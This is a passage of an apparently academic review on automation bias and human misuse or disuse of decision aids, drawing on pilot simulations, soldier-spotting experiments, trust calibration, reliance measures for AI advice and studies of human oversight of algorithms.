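An earlier study, by Mosier, Palmer and Degani in 1992, found a large effect among pilots, who may care more about a missed gauge than students earning course credit do. In a simulated engine fire, an electronic checklist advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not burning. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, report that 75 per cent did so, compared with 25 per cent of those with a traditional checklist.

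In their 1998 study, Mosier and colleagues tested pilots of "glass-cockpit" aircraft, which have computer screens in place of most of the old dials. The pilots flew simulated flights with planned automation failures. Aviation Today describes flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. In one failure, the alerting system gave a false engine fire message. The experimenters had reminded the pilots during preparation that they could check five other indicators of a fire, but virtually all the pilots shut the engine down. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

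The contradiction between what these pilots said and what they did is stronger evidence of a fault in their decision-making than the shutdown alone. A pilot could argue that losing a healthy engine is better than ignoring a fire, but these pilots had said the opposite when asked about the general case.

Mosier and colleagues report that the pilots also tended to "remember" cues they would have expected to see but that had not been there. A pilot might remember other signs of a fire, for instance, when there had been only the message. Perhaps the pilots never looked and their memory supplied the missing cues, which would fit the idea that they relied on the message instead of searching. Or they may have looked briefly and seen what the message had led them to expect. In either case, a pilot's sincere account of having checked is poor evidence that they did.

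According to Jovchevski and colleagues, the 1998 study found that experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors than inexperienced ones. This fits the idea of a learned shortcut, because a pilot who has flown for years with good automation has had more time to get into the habit of not checking it. The finding suggests that expertise alone may not solve the problem. Jovchevski and colleagues also cite a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and others in which wrong recommendations from an AI-based aid made radiologists of all experience levels less accurate at reading mammograms.

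Aids can also narrow the search when people have more time to think than an engine fire allows. In *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) studied 30 airline pilots who used a computer system to change their route during a flight. The researchers were concerned about "brittleness", the tendency of planning tools to fail in situations their designers did not anticipate, because the tools' model of the world is incomplete.

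The pilots used one of three versions of the system. One design led four times as many pilots to accept a poor change to the flight plan. Dzindolet and colleagues report that many pilots who received a poor plan from the computer explored fewer alternatives than pilots who received none, for example by generating fewer plans on the screen. This result is especially useful because it shows the reduced search directly, in the smaller number of plans pilots tried. In the engine-fire trial, an observer sees the shutdown and has to infer that the pilot did not check.

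### Failing to look or choosing to disregard

A pilot who acts on a false fire message may not have read the other instruments, or may have read them and believed the computer instead. Mosier and Skitka's view is about pilots who don't read the other instruments. Skitka's NASA report describes three studies designed to distinguish between these two cases.

In one of them, 70 students imagined that they were flying an aircraft, heard a bang and smelled smoke. The computer reported a fire in engine 1, but the gauges indicated that engine 2 was failing. Each student made 18 choices about which engine to turn off. The experimenters varied the reliability of each source and the distance to the nearest airport. In one case, the computer was right 50 per cent of the time, the gauges were right 80 per cent of the time, and the airport was far away.

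Skitka scored each choice +1 if it followed the computer and −1 if it followed the gauges. The average was 0.01, so the students as a group had no preference for the computer. When one source was more reliable, most students followed it. Similar stories about a car and a nuclear power plant gave averages of −0.01 and 0.04. Skitka concluded that people in the flight simulations had failed to check the gauges, since people shown both sources did not discount the gauges.

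That is a reasonable inference, but the conditions made good judgment easy. The students had no aircraft to fly and no information to gather, and the experimenters told them the reliability of each source as a percentage. The average also hides differences between the students. In the aircraft story, one group leaned towards the computer and the other towards the gauges.

The other two stories suggest that some commission errors have a different cause. In the nuclear story, students tended to follow whichever source recommended shutting down the reactor. The average was 0.36 when the computer recommended it and −0.38 when the gauges did. In the flight simulations, the aid always recommended an action, while the gauges often indicated that none was needed. Some students may have followed the aid's wrong instructions because they preferred acting to waiting, and they might have done the same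 if the instruction had come from a dial.

### How the explanations fare

These results favour the effort explanation over the authority explanation. People with both sources in front of them chose sensibly, as we would expect if misuse comes from avoiding the effort of looking. The effort explanation fits less well with the flight simulation, where aided students reported as much effort as unaided ones. But the questions were about trying to track better and respond faster, and a student could try hard at both without checking the aid.

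The authority explanation still has some support, however. Students who thought the aid made them more accurate committed more errors of both kinds, with correlations of 0.44 for omission errors and 0.59 for commission errors. The text of Skitka's report states that students who thought the aid most reliable made the fewest errors, but the correlations in its table indicate the opposite.

Later work by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick may explain when authority matters. As Jovchevski and colleagues describe it, the researchers found in 2000 that belief in the superiority of computers was only weakly related to commission errors. In earlier work, where all the information was easy to see, this belief had strongly predicted who would follow the computer against the evidence. Perhaps vigilance decides whether people find the contrary evidence, and their view of computers affects what they do after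 finding it. Jovchevski and colleagues call it weak automation bias when people fail to consult available evidence, and strong automation bias when people know the evidence but follow the aid anyway. Mosier and Skitka have a better case for the weak form than for the strong one.

The evidence on responsibility is mixed. In the student experiment, the feeling that the aid had taken over responsibility for the task correlated with commission errors at 0.66, more strongly than any other attitude in the study. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*, which reports one experiment with students and one with commercial pilots, found that participants who felt accountable for how they worked with the automation checked it more and made fewer errors. But when Mosier and colleagues imposed accountability on pilots in the 1998 study, it had no significant effect. Conscientious pilots may be more likely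 both to check the automation and to feel accountable, in which case telling other pilots they are accountable would achieve little.

Adding a second person also made no significant difference to either kind of error in Skitka's report, which compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs. A second person should catch more errors, but sharing responsibility should make each person check less, and the two effects may have cancelled out. Or the second person may have been too busy to help, since the experimenters had given the co-pilots 75 multiplication problems.

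### How the bias relates to misuse

Automation bias is a way of deciding, and misuse is the overreliance that can result from it. The bias does no harm when the aid is right. Peter accepts 1,000 results without checking them himself, and in 900 cases his patients get the correct decision sooner than they would have from a careful reader. Dzindolet and colleagues likewise write that relying on the aid because of the bias is often appropriate and becomes misuse only under certain conditions.

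Misuse can also arise without the bias. Suppose another reader at the hospital, Maria, studies every image in full. She sees a shadow on one and thinks about it, but defers to the aid, which left the image unmarked, because she read in a sales brochure that it is right 99 times in 100. She looked for information and weighed it, but gave the aid too much weight because she believed a false figure. If her own reading would have given better results, she has overrelied on the aid without taking a shortcut.

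Whether calling misuse a "bias" implies a fault depends on what the word means. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, some philosophers treat a bias as a neutral means of coping with uncertainty, and others as a systematic departure from a norm. Mosier and Skitka's definition combines elements of both. A heuristic replacement could be harmless, but the word "vigilant" suggests that the operator should have been watching more closely.

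Jovchevski and colleagues also hold that an error shows automation bias only if contrary evidence was available to the operator, and they would exclude errors caused by an unreasonable workload. These conditions would rule out the errors of the Miami controllers whose frozen screens looked normal and those of the readers at the second clinic, who had 20 seconds per image. This makes the term more useful, because otherwise every error an aid leads to would count as evidence of flawed thinking.

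### Whether the shortcut is sensible

One objection to this view is that a shortcut that usually works may be a good way to decide, and the student experiment supports it. A student who always did what the aid said would have got 88 events right. Students with the aid averaged 88.7, and those without it averaged 83.7. The aided students were also doing several tasks at once, and missing a gauge had no consequences for them outside the laboratory.

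Whether an operator should check depends on what checking costs and what it could prevent. Let *q* be the probability that the aid is wrong in the case at hand, *d* the probability that a check would reveal the error, *L* the loss if the error goes through, and *c* the cost of the check. Checking is worthwhile when

*qdL* > *c*.

The students' aid was wrong in 12 cases out of 100, and checking the gauges or the map would nearly always have revealed the error. Checking was therefore worthwhile if making an error was at least about eight times as bad as having to check. With an aid that fails once in 100,000 cases, an error would have to be at least 100,000 times as bad for checking to be worthwhile.

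Mosier and Skitka can reply that their participants could have kept the benefits of the aid and avoided much of the harm. If the aided students had caught all 12 of the aid's failures and done no worse on the other events, they would have averaged 95. They also did not clearly put the attention they saved to good use, since they were not significantly better at tracking the target than the students without an aid. Constant checking might have made them worse at something else, but the unaided students checked everything and tracked about as well.

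Overall reliability is also the wrong figure to use for *q*. Engine fires are so rare that most fire warnings can be false even when the system is very reliable. The pilot needs to know how likely this particular message is to be wrong. They can find out by checking the other instruments, and a glance is a small burden compared with the loss of an engine.

An aid is also most likely to fail in situations its designers did not foresee, which are the ones where an operator's own search would be most useful. Skitka told Aviation Today that "You cannot program for every possible contingency", and Layton and colleagues had made much the same point about planning tools. Learning on ordinary days that the shortcut works teaches an operator little about unforeseen situations.

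Modern cockpits may make shortcuts riskier in another way. *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world* argues that people can often judge physical cues such as size and colour by intuition, but that digital displays and data whose meaning depends on the system's mode call for more analysis. An experienced pilot can look out of the window and see that it is time to descend, but to judge this from a number on a screen, the pilot must first work out what the number refers to.

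These replies are strongest when good evidence contradicting the aid is easy to find, as in the experiments. They are weaker when the operator would need an hour to find it, or when the other sources are no better than the aid. Then letting the aid decide may be the best available policy, even if the operator adopts it out of laziness.

The theory also does not account for people who rely on aids too little. Dzindolet and colleagues point out that automation bias cannot explain why someone would see an aid's advice and ignore it, as Ruth does at the hospital. In their experiments on spotting soldiers in photographs, most students who had to answer before seeing the aid's answers later preferred their own judgment to that of a more accurate aid. To explain both too much and too little reliance, a theory has to include what operators think of their own ability as well as what they think of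 the machine.

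## The view that misuse is a wrong choice between the aid and oneself

Dzindolet and colleagues proposed a theory of both too much and too little reliance that treats reliance as a choice between the aid's answer and one's own. A rational decision maker chooses whichever is likely to give the better result. Misuse is relying on the aid when ignoring it would bring larger gains or smaller losses, and disuse is ignoring the aid when relying on it would.

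On this view, whether relying on an aid is misuse depends partly on the operator's own skill, so accepting the X-ray aid's advice might be sensible for a trainee and misuse for a senior radiologist.

The definition leaves open whose gains count. A reader who accepts every mark to go home early may be making a choice that is good for him but bad for the patients. To call that misuse, we have to define the payoff by the purpose of the job, which here is to diagnose correctly without using too much staff time.

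### How operators compare the aid with themselves

Operators seldom know exactly how accurate they or their aids are, so they have to compare estimates to choose between the aid and themselves. Dzindolet and colleagues call the result of this comparison the aid's "perceived utility", which is high when operators think the aid is better than they are. Operators who overestimate the aid relative to themselves may misuse it, and those who underestimate it may disuse it.

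Part of the evidence came from experiments in the early 1990s in which John Lee and Neville Moray had participants run a simulated orange juice plant for two hours a day over three days. Participants could control each of three subsystems by hand or leave it to the automation, and one subsystem failed from time to time. They rarely changed their settings within a session, even after failures, although an earlier theory predicted that trust would fall quickly after a failure, which should have led them to take over. Their use of the automation was related to how they rated its ability compared with their own.

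People can misjudge both their own performance and the aid's. Dzindolet and colleagues expected people to overrate themselves, because psychologists had found that people exaggerate their share of joint work and the number of tasks they can finish in a given time. People may also overrate a machine they have not yet used. In one experiment, students were about to search 200 photographs for soldiers. Half expected to see a computer's answers first, and half expected to see a previous participant's. The experimenters warned both groups that their helper was not perfect. On average, the students predicted that the computer would make about 14 errors and the person about 46.

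Dzindolet and colleagues called this expectation a "bias toward automation". The term is easy to confuse with automation bias, which means using an aid's output as a shortcut. They thought people might also use another person's answer this way.

Operators who overrate themselves are more likely to disuse an aid, and those who overrate the aid are more likely to misuse it. Because the theory includes both errors, it can explain almost any result afterwards, and predicting a result requires first measuring how operators rate both themselves and the aid. Its sharper prediction is that a more reliable aid will change what operators do only if they come to see it as better than themselves. Raising an aid's reliability from 60 to 75 per cent should make little difference to someone who believes they are right 80 per cent of the time. Dzindolet and colleagues used this to explain why operators relied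 more on more reliable automation in some experiments but not in others.

### Three sources of wrong choices

In *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse*, Beck, Dzindolet and Pierce (2002) sorted the causes of wrong choices into three types. In a recognition error, the operator does not realise that both the automated and the manual option are available. In an appraisal error, the operator misjudges how good one or both options are. In an action error, the operator knows which option has the worse expected result and chooses it anyway.

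A new reader at the invented hospital might wrongly believe that the rules require him to refer every patient whose image the aid marks. That would be a recognition error, and his supervisor could correct it by telling him he may overrule the aid. Maria, who believed the sales brochure, made an appraisal error, and accurate figures might have helped her. Neither remedy would do much to help a reader who knows that she judges chest-surgery patients better than the aid does but accepts its answer anyway.

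Rivalry with the machine may explain some action errors. In *Effects of Human—Machine Competition on Intent Errors in a Target Detection Task*, Beck, McKinney and colleagues (2009) studied what they called John Henry effects, after the railway worker of American folklore who raced a steam drill by hand. They hypothesised that the more people were personally invested in doing well without automation, the less willing they would be to use it.

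Rivalry with the aid would lead to disuse, so misuse by action error needs another explanation. The operator may be tired, or may expect less blame for an error if the aid made it too. Relying on the aid then brings rest or protection from blame, and the choice looks irrational only if these do not count as gains. Whether there are true action errors therefore depends on whose payoff the observer uses to judge the choice.

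### Trust matched to capability

Lee and See approached the choice through trust, which they define as the attitude that an agent, which can be a machine, will help a person achieve their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Trust is an attitude and reliance is behaviour, so the two do not always match. Beliefs about the automation shape trust, and trust shapes the intention to rely on it. Circumstances, such as a lack of time to set the automation up, then determine whether the operator acts on that intention.

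Lee and See defined calibration as the match between an operator's trust in automation and the automation's capability. Overtrust, where trust exceeds capability, can lead to misuse, and distrust can lead to disuse. They defined resolution as how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. An operator with poor resolution might trust an aid that is right 60 per cent of the time nearly as much as one that is right 95 per cent of the time.

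The third term, specificity, is whether trust depends on the particular function and situation. Someone may trust an autopilot to hold altitude but not to land. Anna shows specificity when she reads chest-surgery cases in full because the aid often fails on them.

Operators can base their trust in an aid on what it has done, how it works, or why its designers built it. Lee and See call these bases performance, process and purpose. A track record alone may give an operator a good idea of the aid's average reliability. Knowing how the aid works can also suggest where it will fail, which the average does not show.

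A general inclination to trust machines does not necessarily lead to misuse. Lee and See cite an experiment in which, when the automation's reliability was constant, people who scored high on a scale of potential complacency detected 53.4 per cent of its failures, compared with 18.7 per cent for low scorers. They suggested that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the machine, but called for more research.

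An operator whose trust in an aid is perfectly calibrated can still make the wrong choice if she misjudges her own accuracy. Suppose she correctly believes that the aid is right 75 per cent of the time, but thinks she is right only 60 per cent of the time when the true figure is 85. She will misuse the aid by relying on it when her own judgement is more accurate. Lee and See's account can accommodate this case because it treats self-confidence as a separate influence on reliance, but the choice view makes the comparison between the aid and oneself central.

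### The soldier-spotting experiments

The US Army became interested in the subject partly because soldiers had attacked their own side. Two new systems let a gunner send a microwave or laser signal to a possible target, and a returned signal identified the target as a friend. In *Predicting misuse and disuse of combat identification systems*, Dzindolet et al. (2001) examined misuse and disuse together in a simpler laboratory task with 91 college students, some of whom worked without an aid.

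The students viewed 226 slides of the terrain at Fort Sill, an Army post in Oklahoma, each for about three-quarters of a second. About half the slides showed one soldier in some degree of camouflage. After each slide, students with an aid saw its verdict, "present" with a red circle or "absent" with a green one, before giving their own answer. They could take as long as they liked to answer, and the experimenters told them that missing a soldier and reporting one who wasn't there were equally serious errors. The aid was right about 60, 75 or 90 per cent of the time, depending on the group, and the students knew the figure.

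Dzindolet and colleagues measured misuse as the probability that a student erred when the aid was wrong, and disuse as the probability that a student erred when it was right. Misuse was .27 and disuse was .13. Misuse exceeded disuse at every level of reliability, and the researchers concluded that students were more likely to err by relying on the aid than by ignoring it.

The experimenters calculated these figures using signal detection theory, which separates the ability to tell two things apart from a general readiness to say yes. They plotted correct detections against false alarms and took the area outside the curve as the error rate, rather than the percentage of wrong answers. On this scale, 0 is perfect and .5 is guessing, much as with ordinary error rates on this task.

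In a second group of studies, the students had to answer and rate their confidence before they saw the aid's answer. After 200 slides, the experimenters told some of them how many errors they and the aid had made. The students could then earn a 50-cent cafeteria coupon for each correct answer in ten randomly chosen trials, and had to choose whether to be paid for their own answers or the aid's. Of those who learned that the aid was far better, 81 per cent chose their own. In a similar study by some of the same researchers, 67 per cent ignored an aid that had made half as many errors as they had.

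The students lost little by choosing their own answers over the aid's. For example, a student who was right 80 per cent of the time could expect $4.00 in coupons from their own answers and $4.50 from those of an aid that was right 90 per cent of the time. Many people might give up 50 cents to be judged on their own work.

The students' written reasons suggest that some did. In one of the studies, nearly a quarter said they trusted the aid less than themselves, which may indicate an appraisal error. Others felt they ought to be paid for what they had done, and one wrote that this seemed "more 'fair' to me". A student who gave up money for fairness had not necessarily misjudged anything. Students gave such moral reasons more often when the helper was another person (44 per cent) than when it was a machine (17 per cent).

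Comparing the two sets of results, Dzindolet and colleagues noted that misuse was more common when the advice came first and could serve as a shortcut, whereas disuse was more common when it came after the student's own answer. They called this "indirect evidence" of automation bias, but it is weak evidence about the effect of order because the studies measured different things. The first experiment counted errors on individual slides, while the later studies recorded a single choice about payment after all the slides. A student could rely heavily on the aid while searching the slides and still want to be paid for their own answers. To isolate the effect of order, experimenters would have to randomly assign students to see the advice before or after their first answer, let everyone give a final answer, and count the same errors in both groups.

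The effect of higher stakes is also uncertain. Dzindolet and colleagues thought that soldiers in combat would put so much effort into the task that misuse might disappear and disuse become the main danger. They cited interviews in which Gulf War soldiers said they had turned off their automated systems. But they predicted that larger rewards would have reduced disuse in the coupon studies. If high stakes make people work harder themselves, it is not obvious why they would also make people more willing to accept a machine's answers. None of these studies varied the stakes.

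### Single cases and policies

Dzindolet and colleagues defined misuse by the result a rational person could expect, but measured it by errors in cases where the aid turned out to be wrong. The same behaviour can therefore count as misuse by one standard but not the other.

Suppose a person sorts 1,000 photographs by whether they show a soldier, and half of them do. The person alone is right 70 per cent of the time, and an aid is right 90 per cent of the time. Each is as accurate on photographs with a soldier as on those without, and their errors are independent. The person cannot tell which of the aid's answers are wrong.

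| | Aid right | Aid wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person right when working alone | 630 | 70 | 700 |
| Person wrong when working alone | 270 | 30 | 300 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

The two would disagree on 340 photographs, and the aid would be right on 270 of them, or 79 per cent. The person should therefore follow the aid even when their own eyes suggest otherwise. If the person follows it on a share *w* of the photographs, chosen at random, the expected number of errors is

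300 − 200*w*.

This is lowest when *w* is 1. Always following the aid produces 100 errors, and no other policy open to this person does better.

The person does not misuse the aid when misuse is judged by policy, but does as badly as possible when it is judged by single cases, because they err all 100 times that the aid errs. Someone with the same ability who always ignored the aid would err in only 30 of those cases, and so would seem much less prone to misuse despite making three times as many errors overall.

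Even as a count of the harm done by the aid, 100 is too high. If the person and the aid err independently, the person would have made 30 of those 100 errors without the aid, so the aid is responsible for 70. It also prevents 270 errors, for a net gain of 200. The errors may not be independent, because a blurred photograph can mislead both the person and the aid. The number of photographs that both get wrong could be anywhere from 0 to 100. If it were 100, the aid would have caused none of the person's errors. The net gain would still be 200, because it depends only on how many errors each makes in total.

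A policy can also depend on what the aid advises. At the invented hospital, only half of the aid's marks are correct. Suppose a reader there is right 70 per cent of the time on sick and healthy patients alike, and makes errors independently of the aid. This reader should judge the 180 marked images unaided and accept that the other 820 are healthy. That gives about 64 errors, 54 on the marked images and 10 on the unmarked ones, compared with 100 for always accepting the aid's advice. If Peter can read this well and the extra accuracy is worth his time, he misuses the aid by the policy standard too.

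The same reasoning changes what the .27 and .13 from the soldier experiment mean. Any student who gives the aid some weight will tend to err more often when it is wrong than when it is right. Suppose a student adopts the aid's answer on a share *w* of the slides, whatever they show, and otherwise works alone with an error rate *u*. The student's error rates are then

*w* + (1 − *w*)*u* when the aid is wrong, and

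(1 − *w*)*u* when it is right.

The difference between them is *w*, the weight given to the aid, but it does not show whether that weight was too large. If we treat the published figures as ordinary error rates, *w* is .14 and *u* is about .15. The students would then have followed the aid on roughly one slide in seven, and would have got about 15 per cent of the slides wrong when working alone.

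With an aid that was right 90 per cent of the time, such a student would err on about 14 per cent of slides. Always following the aid would have reduced this to 10 per cent, so the student relied on it too little. With an aid that was right 60 per cent of the time, the same student would err on about 19 per cent of slides and would have done better alone. "Misuse" exceeds "disuse" in both cases, although by the policy standard the student disuses the first aid and misuses the second.

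This model is crude because it applies the same averages to all three groups, and real students probably followed the aid more when they were unsure. The students who worked without an aid are a better baseline than the 15 per cent estimate. Only errors above their error rate on the same slides could count as harm done by the aid's wrong answers.

### Measures of reliance on AI advice

Researchers who study AI advice have had to choose between the same two standards. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments, most published between 2023 and 2025, and finds three approaches and little agreement on which to use.

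Ten of the studies took what Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view, which is the single-case standard. They count a final answer that follows wrong advice as overreliance, and one that rejects correct advice as underreliance. This standard gives the person in the photograph example the worst possible score for overreliance, because it counts even the 30 errors that the person would have made anyway.

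Another ten studies used a pair of measures that Max Schemmer and colleagues introduced in 2023. Both require the person to answer once before seeing the advice and again afterwards. *Relative AI reliance* is how often the person switched to the right answer when they were wrong at first and the AI was right. *Relative self-reliance* is how often the person kept their answer when they were right at first and the AI was wrong. Both measures exclude cases where the person and the AI were both wrong, as they should.

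But they still judge single cases. The person who always follows the aid scores 270 out of 270 on relative AI reliance and 0 out of 70 on relative self-reliance. To score perfectly on both, the person would have to recognise the aid's errors, which the example assumes nobody in that position can do. Raees and Papangelis accept this consequence, writing that relying on every decision of a highly accurate system may improve performance but is "not appropriate", because the users are merely complying.

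The remaining two studies measured "dominance", or how far the technology sways people for better or worse. This approach also compares the first answer with the final one in each case. In the example, the 270 corrected errors would count as beneficial and the 70 new ones as detrimental. Subtracting the second number from the first gives the net effect of the policy, but doesn't show whether a better policy was available.

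Asking for a first answer can change the behaviour under study. Peter uses the advice to avoid forming a judgment, and people who have already given an answer cannot do that. Twenty of the 22 studies used this two-step method in at least some of their experiments. Researchers who show the advice first can still estimate the errors people would have made anyway by giving the same cases to a separate group without the AI. That estimate applies to the group, so it cannot be used to identify which of one person's errors the advice caused.

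Some common measures do not use either standard because they record only how much people rely on advice. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, describe several. Agreement is how often the final answer matches the AI's, and the switch fraction is how often people change their answer to adopt it. For numerical estimates, the weight of advice is

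(final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer).

Someone who first guesses 40, is told 60 by an adviser, and settles on 50 has given the advice a weight of 0.5. Whether that weight is too high depends on how accurate the person and the adviser are.

Ibrahim and colleagues also describe studies that compare the accuracy of people using an AI with that of people working alone. This comparison is a simple form of the policy standard. The person in the photograph example easily meets the standard, with 900 correct answers using the aid and 700 alone. But someone who got 750 right with the same aid would also meet it, even though following the aid would have given them 150 more correct answers.

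Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, use a stricter form of the policy standard, comparing a person's results with those of a rational decision maker. They divide the shortfall into *reliance loss*, which comes from following the AI too often or too seldom, and *discrimination loss*, which comes from failing to tell when the AI is the better choice. To separate the two, they calculate the best score a rational decision maker could reach while following the AI exactly as often as the person did.

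Suppose the person in the photograph example can now see whether a photograph is blurred. Of the 340 disagreements, 240 involve blurred photographs, and the aid is right on 230 of them. The other 100 involve clear photographs, and the aid is right on only 40 of these, while the person is right on 60. The person does best by following the aid on the blurred photographs and their own judgment on the clear ones. Together with the 630 photographs that both get right, this gives 920 correct answers.

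A person who always follows the aid gets 900 right. The reliance loss is 20 answers, and there is no discrimination loss, because anyone who always followed the aid would get the same score. Another person follows the aid in the ideal number of disagreements, 240, but picks them at random and gets about 841 right. The whole loss of 79 answers is discrimination loss. Guo and colleagues express reliance loss as a share of a reference difference in score, but the division works in the same way. This division roughly matches Lee and See's distinction between the right level of trust and trust that varies with the aid's capability.

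In the original example, with no blur to go by, the measures judge the person who always follows the aid as follows:

| Measure | Standard | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional overreliance | Single cases | 100 of 100, the worst possible |
| Relative self-reliance | Single cases, leaving out those where both were wrong | 0 of 70, the worst possible |
| Relative AI reliance | Single cases, leaving out those where both were right | 270 of 270, the best possible |
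| Accuracy with the aid and alone | Policy | 900 against 700 |
| Reliance and discrimination loss | Policy | No loss of either kind |

Single-case measures can still be useful to a designer. If people follow nearly all of an AI's wrong advice, the designer knows that the explanations or warnings are not helping them spot its errors. But the same figure does not show that the people chose badly.

All these measures are harder to apply when the AI produces an essay or a plan. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that, over many exchanges, a person may accept part of such an answer, reject another part, and adopt the way a third part frames the problem. There may also be no correct answer to compare the AI's answer with. They suggest measuring how much of the AI's text remains in the final version and whether people check its sources.

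They also suggest judging reliance by its outcome. A person overrelies on a language model if they rely on it and fail to achieve the desired outcome, and underrelies if they don't use it and fail when only using it would have brought success. Only the second definition considers what would have happened if the person had chosen differently. Under the first, someone who competes with 200 other applicants for a job, follows a model's advice on the application and is rejected would count as overreliant, even though almost everyone who applied without the model failed too. Requiring that the person would have succeeded without the model would correct this, but the definition would still judge a single case. To judge a policy of following the model's advice, a researcher would have to compare how often similar applicants get jobs with and without it.

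## The view that misuse is produced by design and management

By the time an operator chooses between an aid's answer and their own, designers and managers have already decided what the aid does, how long each case may take and how much practice the operator gets at working unaided. Some researchers look for the causes of misuse in those earlier decisions, treating misuse as a result of abuse.

### What automation leaves for people to do

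Lisanne Bainbridge made the classic argument for this view in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about industrial process plants, with some examples from cockpits. She described designers who think operators are unreliable and therefore automate as much as they can. The automation handles the easy parts of the job, and the operators have to do the rest, watch the automation, and take over when it fails.

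People are bad at monitoring automated systems. Bainbridge cited vigilance research from 1950, which found that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. An alarm can monitor the system instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

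Taking over is harder still because the operator is out of practice. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level smoothly and in few steps, while a novice makes it swing above and below the target. Bainbridge argued that an experienced operator who has only monitored for a long time may have become a novice again. If the readings swing after he takes over, he can't easily tell whether the plant is faulty or he has overcorrected. He also lacks an up-to-date picture of the process. Operators who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but an emergency leaves no time for that. The plant is also probably behaving abnormally, so he needs more skill than usual.

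Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants relied on skills their operators had gained by running them by hand, and that later generations would lack those skills. In *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years*, Strauch (2017) finds that the problems she described remain. Strauch also cites a supporting experiment by Wickens and Kessel, in which people noticed system failures better when they controlled the system by hand than when they monitored automation that did so. *On the road to autonomy, remember the operator* (2016), a news item about an article by the engineer Mica Endsley, quotes her similar conclusion that an "automation conundrum" would undermine safety in many applications for as long as automated systems need human oversight.

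Bainbridge's argument about vigilance applies to only part of the work with a decision aid. At the invented hospital, very few unmarked images show disease. Attention fades when a reader searches them for missed cases, so the argument helps to explain omission errors. But half of the marks are false, so monotony is a poor explanation for accepting them all.

Another of Bainbridge's arguments applies directly to decision aids. When an organisation installs a computer because it decides better than people do, and then asks a person to check its decisions, she said that person has "an impossible task". He can't follow the computer's reasoning at the speed at which it works, so he can only judge whether its results seem acceptable. If human judgment was inadequate for making the decisions, he has no good basis for rejecting any particular result.

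That conclusion is too strong for an aid that is better on average but worse in cases people can recognise. Anna can check the aid because she knows it often fails on patients who have had chest surgery. Without knowledge like this, or evidence the aid did not use, she would be in the position Bainbridge described.

Most of Bainbridge's remedies require extra spending or reduce efficiency. Operators could control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator. If people must check a computer's decisions in detail, it should use methods and work at a pace they can follow, even if other methods are technically more efficient. She thought the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get little practice at intervening. Managers who buy automation to save on staff are unlikely to have budgeted for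 that training.

### Who takes the blame, and for what task

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that accident reports and news stories tend to blame the nearest human operator, who may have had little control over what happened, even when designers and managers created the conditions for misuse. Elish calls this operator a "moral crumple zone" because they absorb the blame and so protect the reputation of the technology, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. She draws mainly on accidents such as the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island.

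Certification rules can have this effect even when nobody intends it. Elish explains that an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take control. Suppose it hands over in time to a pilot who is out of practice and confused, and the aircraft crashes. The autopilot worked correctly by that standard, and no certificate covers how the pilot and autopilot work together, so the pilot is the only part of the system that can have malfunctioned.

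Elish writes about who gets blamed for accidents rather than why people overrely on automation, but her argument affects how to interpret the evidence. If investigators and journalists tend to look no further than the operator, a count of accidents attributed to operators will overstate how much of the problem starts with them. She also limits her claim, expecting moral crumple zones to form soon after a highly publicised event. When the Therac-25 radiation machine gave patients massive overdoses, blame went to the manufacturer's software, but the public heard about those accidents only after months of inquiry.

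Ben Green of the University of Michigan makes a related argument about laws and official policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), which examined 41 policies that require people to oversee algorithms used by governments. Green found that these policies assume people can oversee the algorithms, although the evidence suggests that they often can't. He also found that the promise of oversight makes it easier for agencies to adopt faulty algorithms, while frontline staff take the blame for the results. In *Green: Can having a human reviewer make algorithms fairer?* (Hindi, 2025), he says that these overseers are often "on a tight schedule" and have many cases to review.

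If Green is right, a rule meant to prevent misuse can itself be close to abuse, because the legislator who writes it, though not a designer or manager, assigns a task without finding out whether anyone can perform it.

Green cites mixed evidence on whether people can oversee algorithms. Police officers have followed algorithms too readily, while judges have often overridden them. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, child-welfare staff who worked with a risk score caught many of its errors. This evidence supports the conclusion that an agency should not count on human oversight until it has shown that its own staff can provide it, but not the broader claim that people can't oversee algorithms.

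### A weak claim and a strong one

Bainbridge, Elish and Green could be cited to support either of two claims. The weaker claim, which Parasuraman and Riley held, is that abuse makes misuse more likely. The stronger claim is that misuse is only the effect of abuse on the operator's behavior, so that every case of overreliance results from a designer's or manager's failure, and removing those failures would also remove misuse.

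The weak claim has good support. The flight-planning study by Layton and colleagues showed that an aid's design can greatly affect how many people accept its poor advice. A designer who ignores such effects will sometimes pick the worse design. But bad conditions don't always make people rely more on the machine. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present on the night shift or the operators would switch the process to manual. She also cited a 1972 study in which people let a computer do most of the task assignment when they had little to do, but overrode it much more often when they were busy. Overloading staff may therefore lead to disuse rather than misuse.

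Differences between operators are the main difficulty for the strong claim. In the student experiment with the joystick, everyone who had the aid used the same one, with the same instructions and the same workload. They followed its wrong instructions 65 per cent of the time on average. If every student had been equally likely to follow them, with chance alone deciding each case, the share following all six would have been at most

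0.65⁶ ≈ 0.075,

or about one student in 13. In fact nearly a quarter did, so the students really differed in how much they relied on the aid. The design can't explain that difference, because it was the same for all of them.

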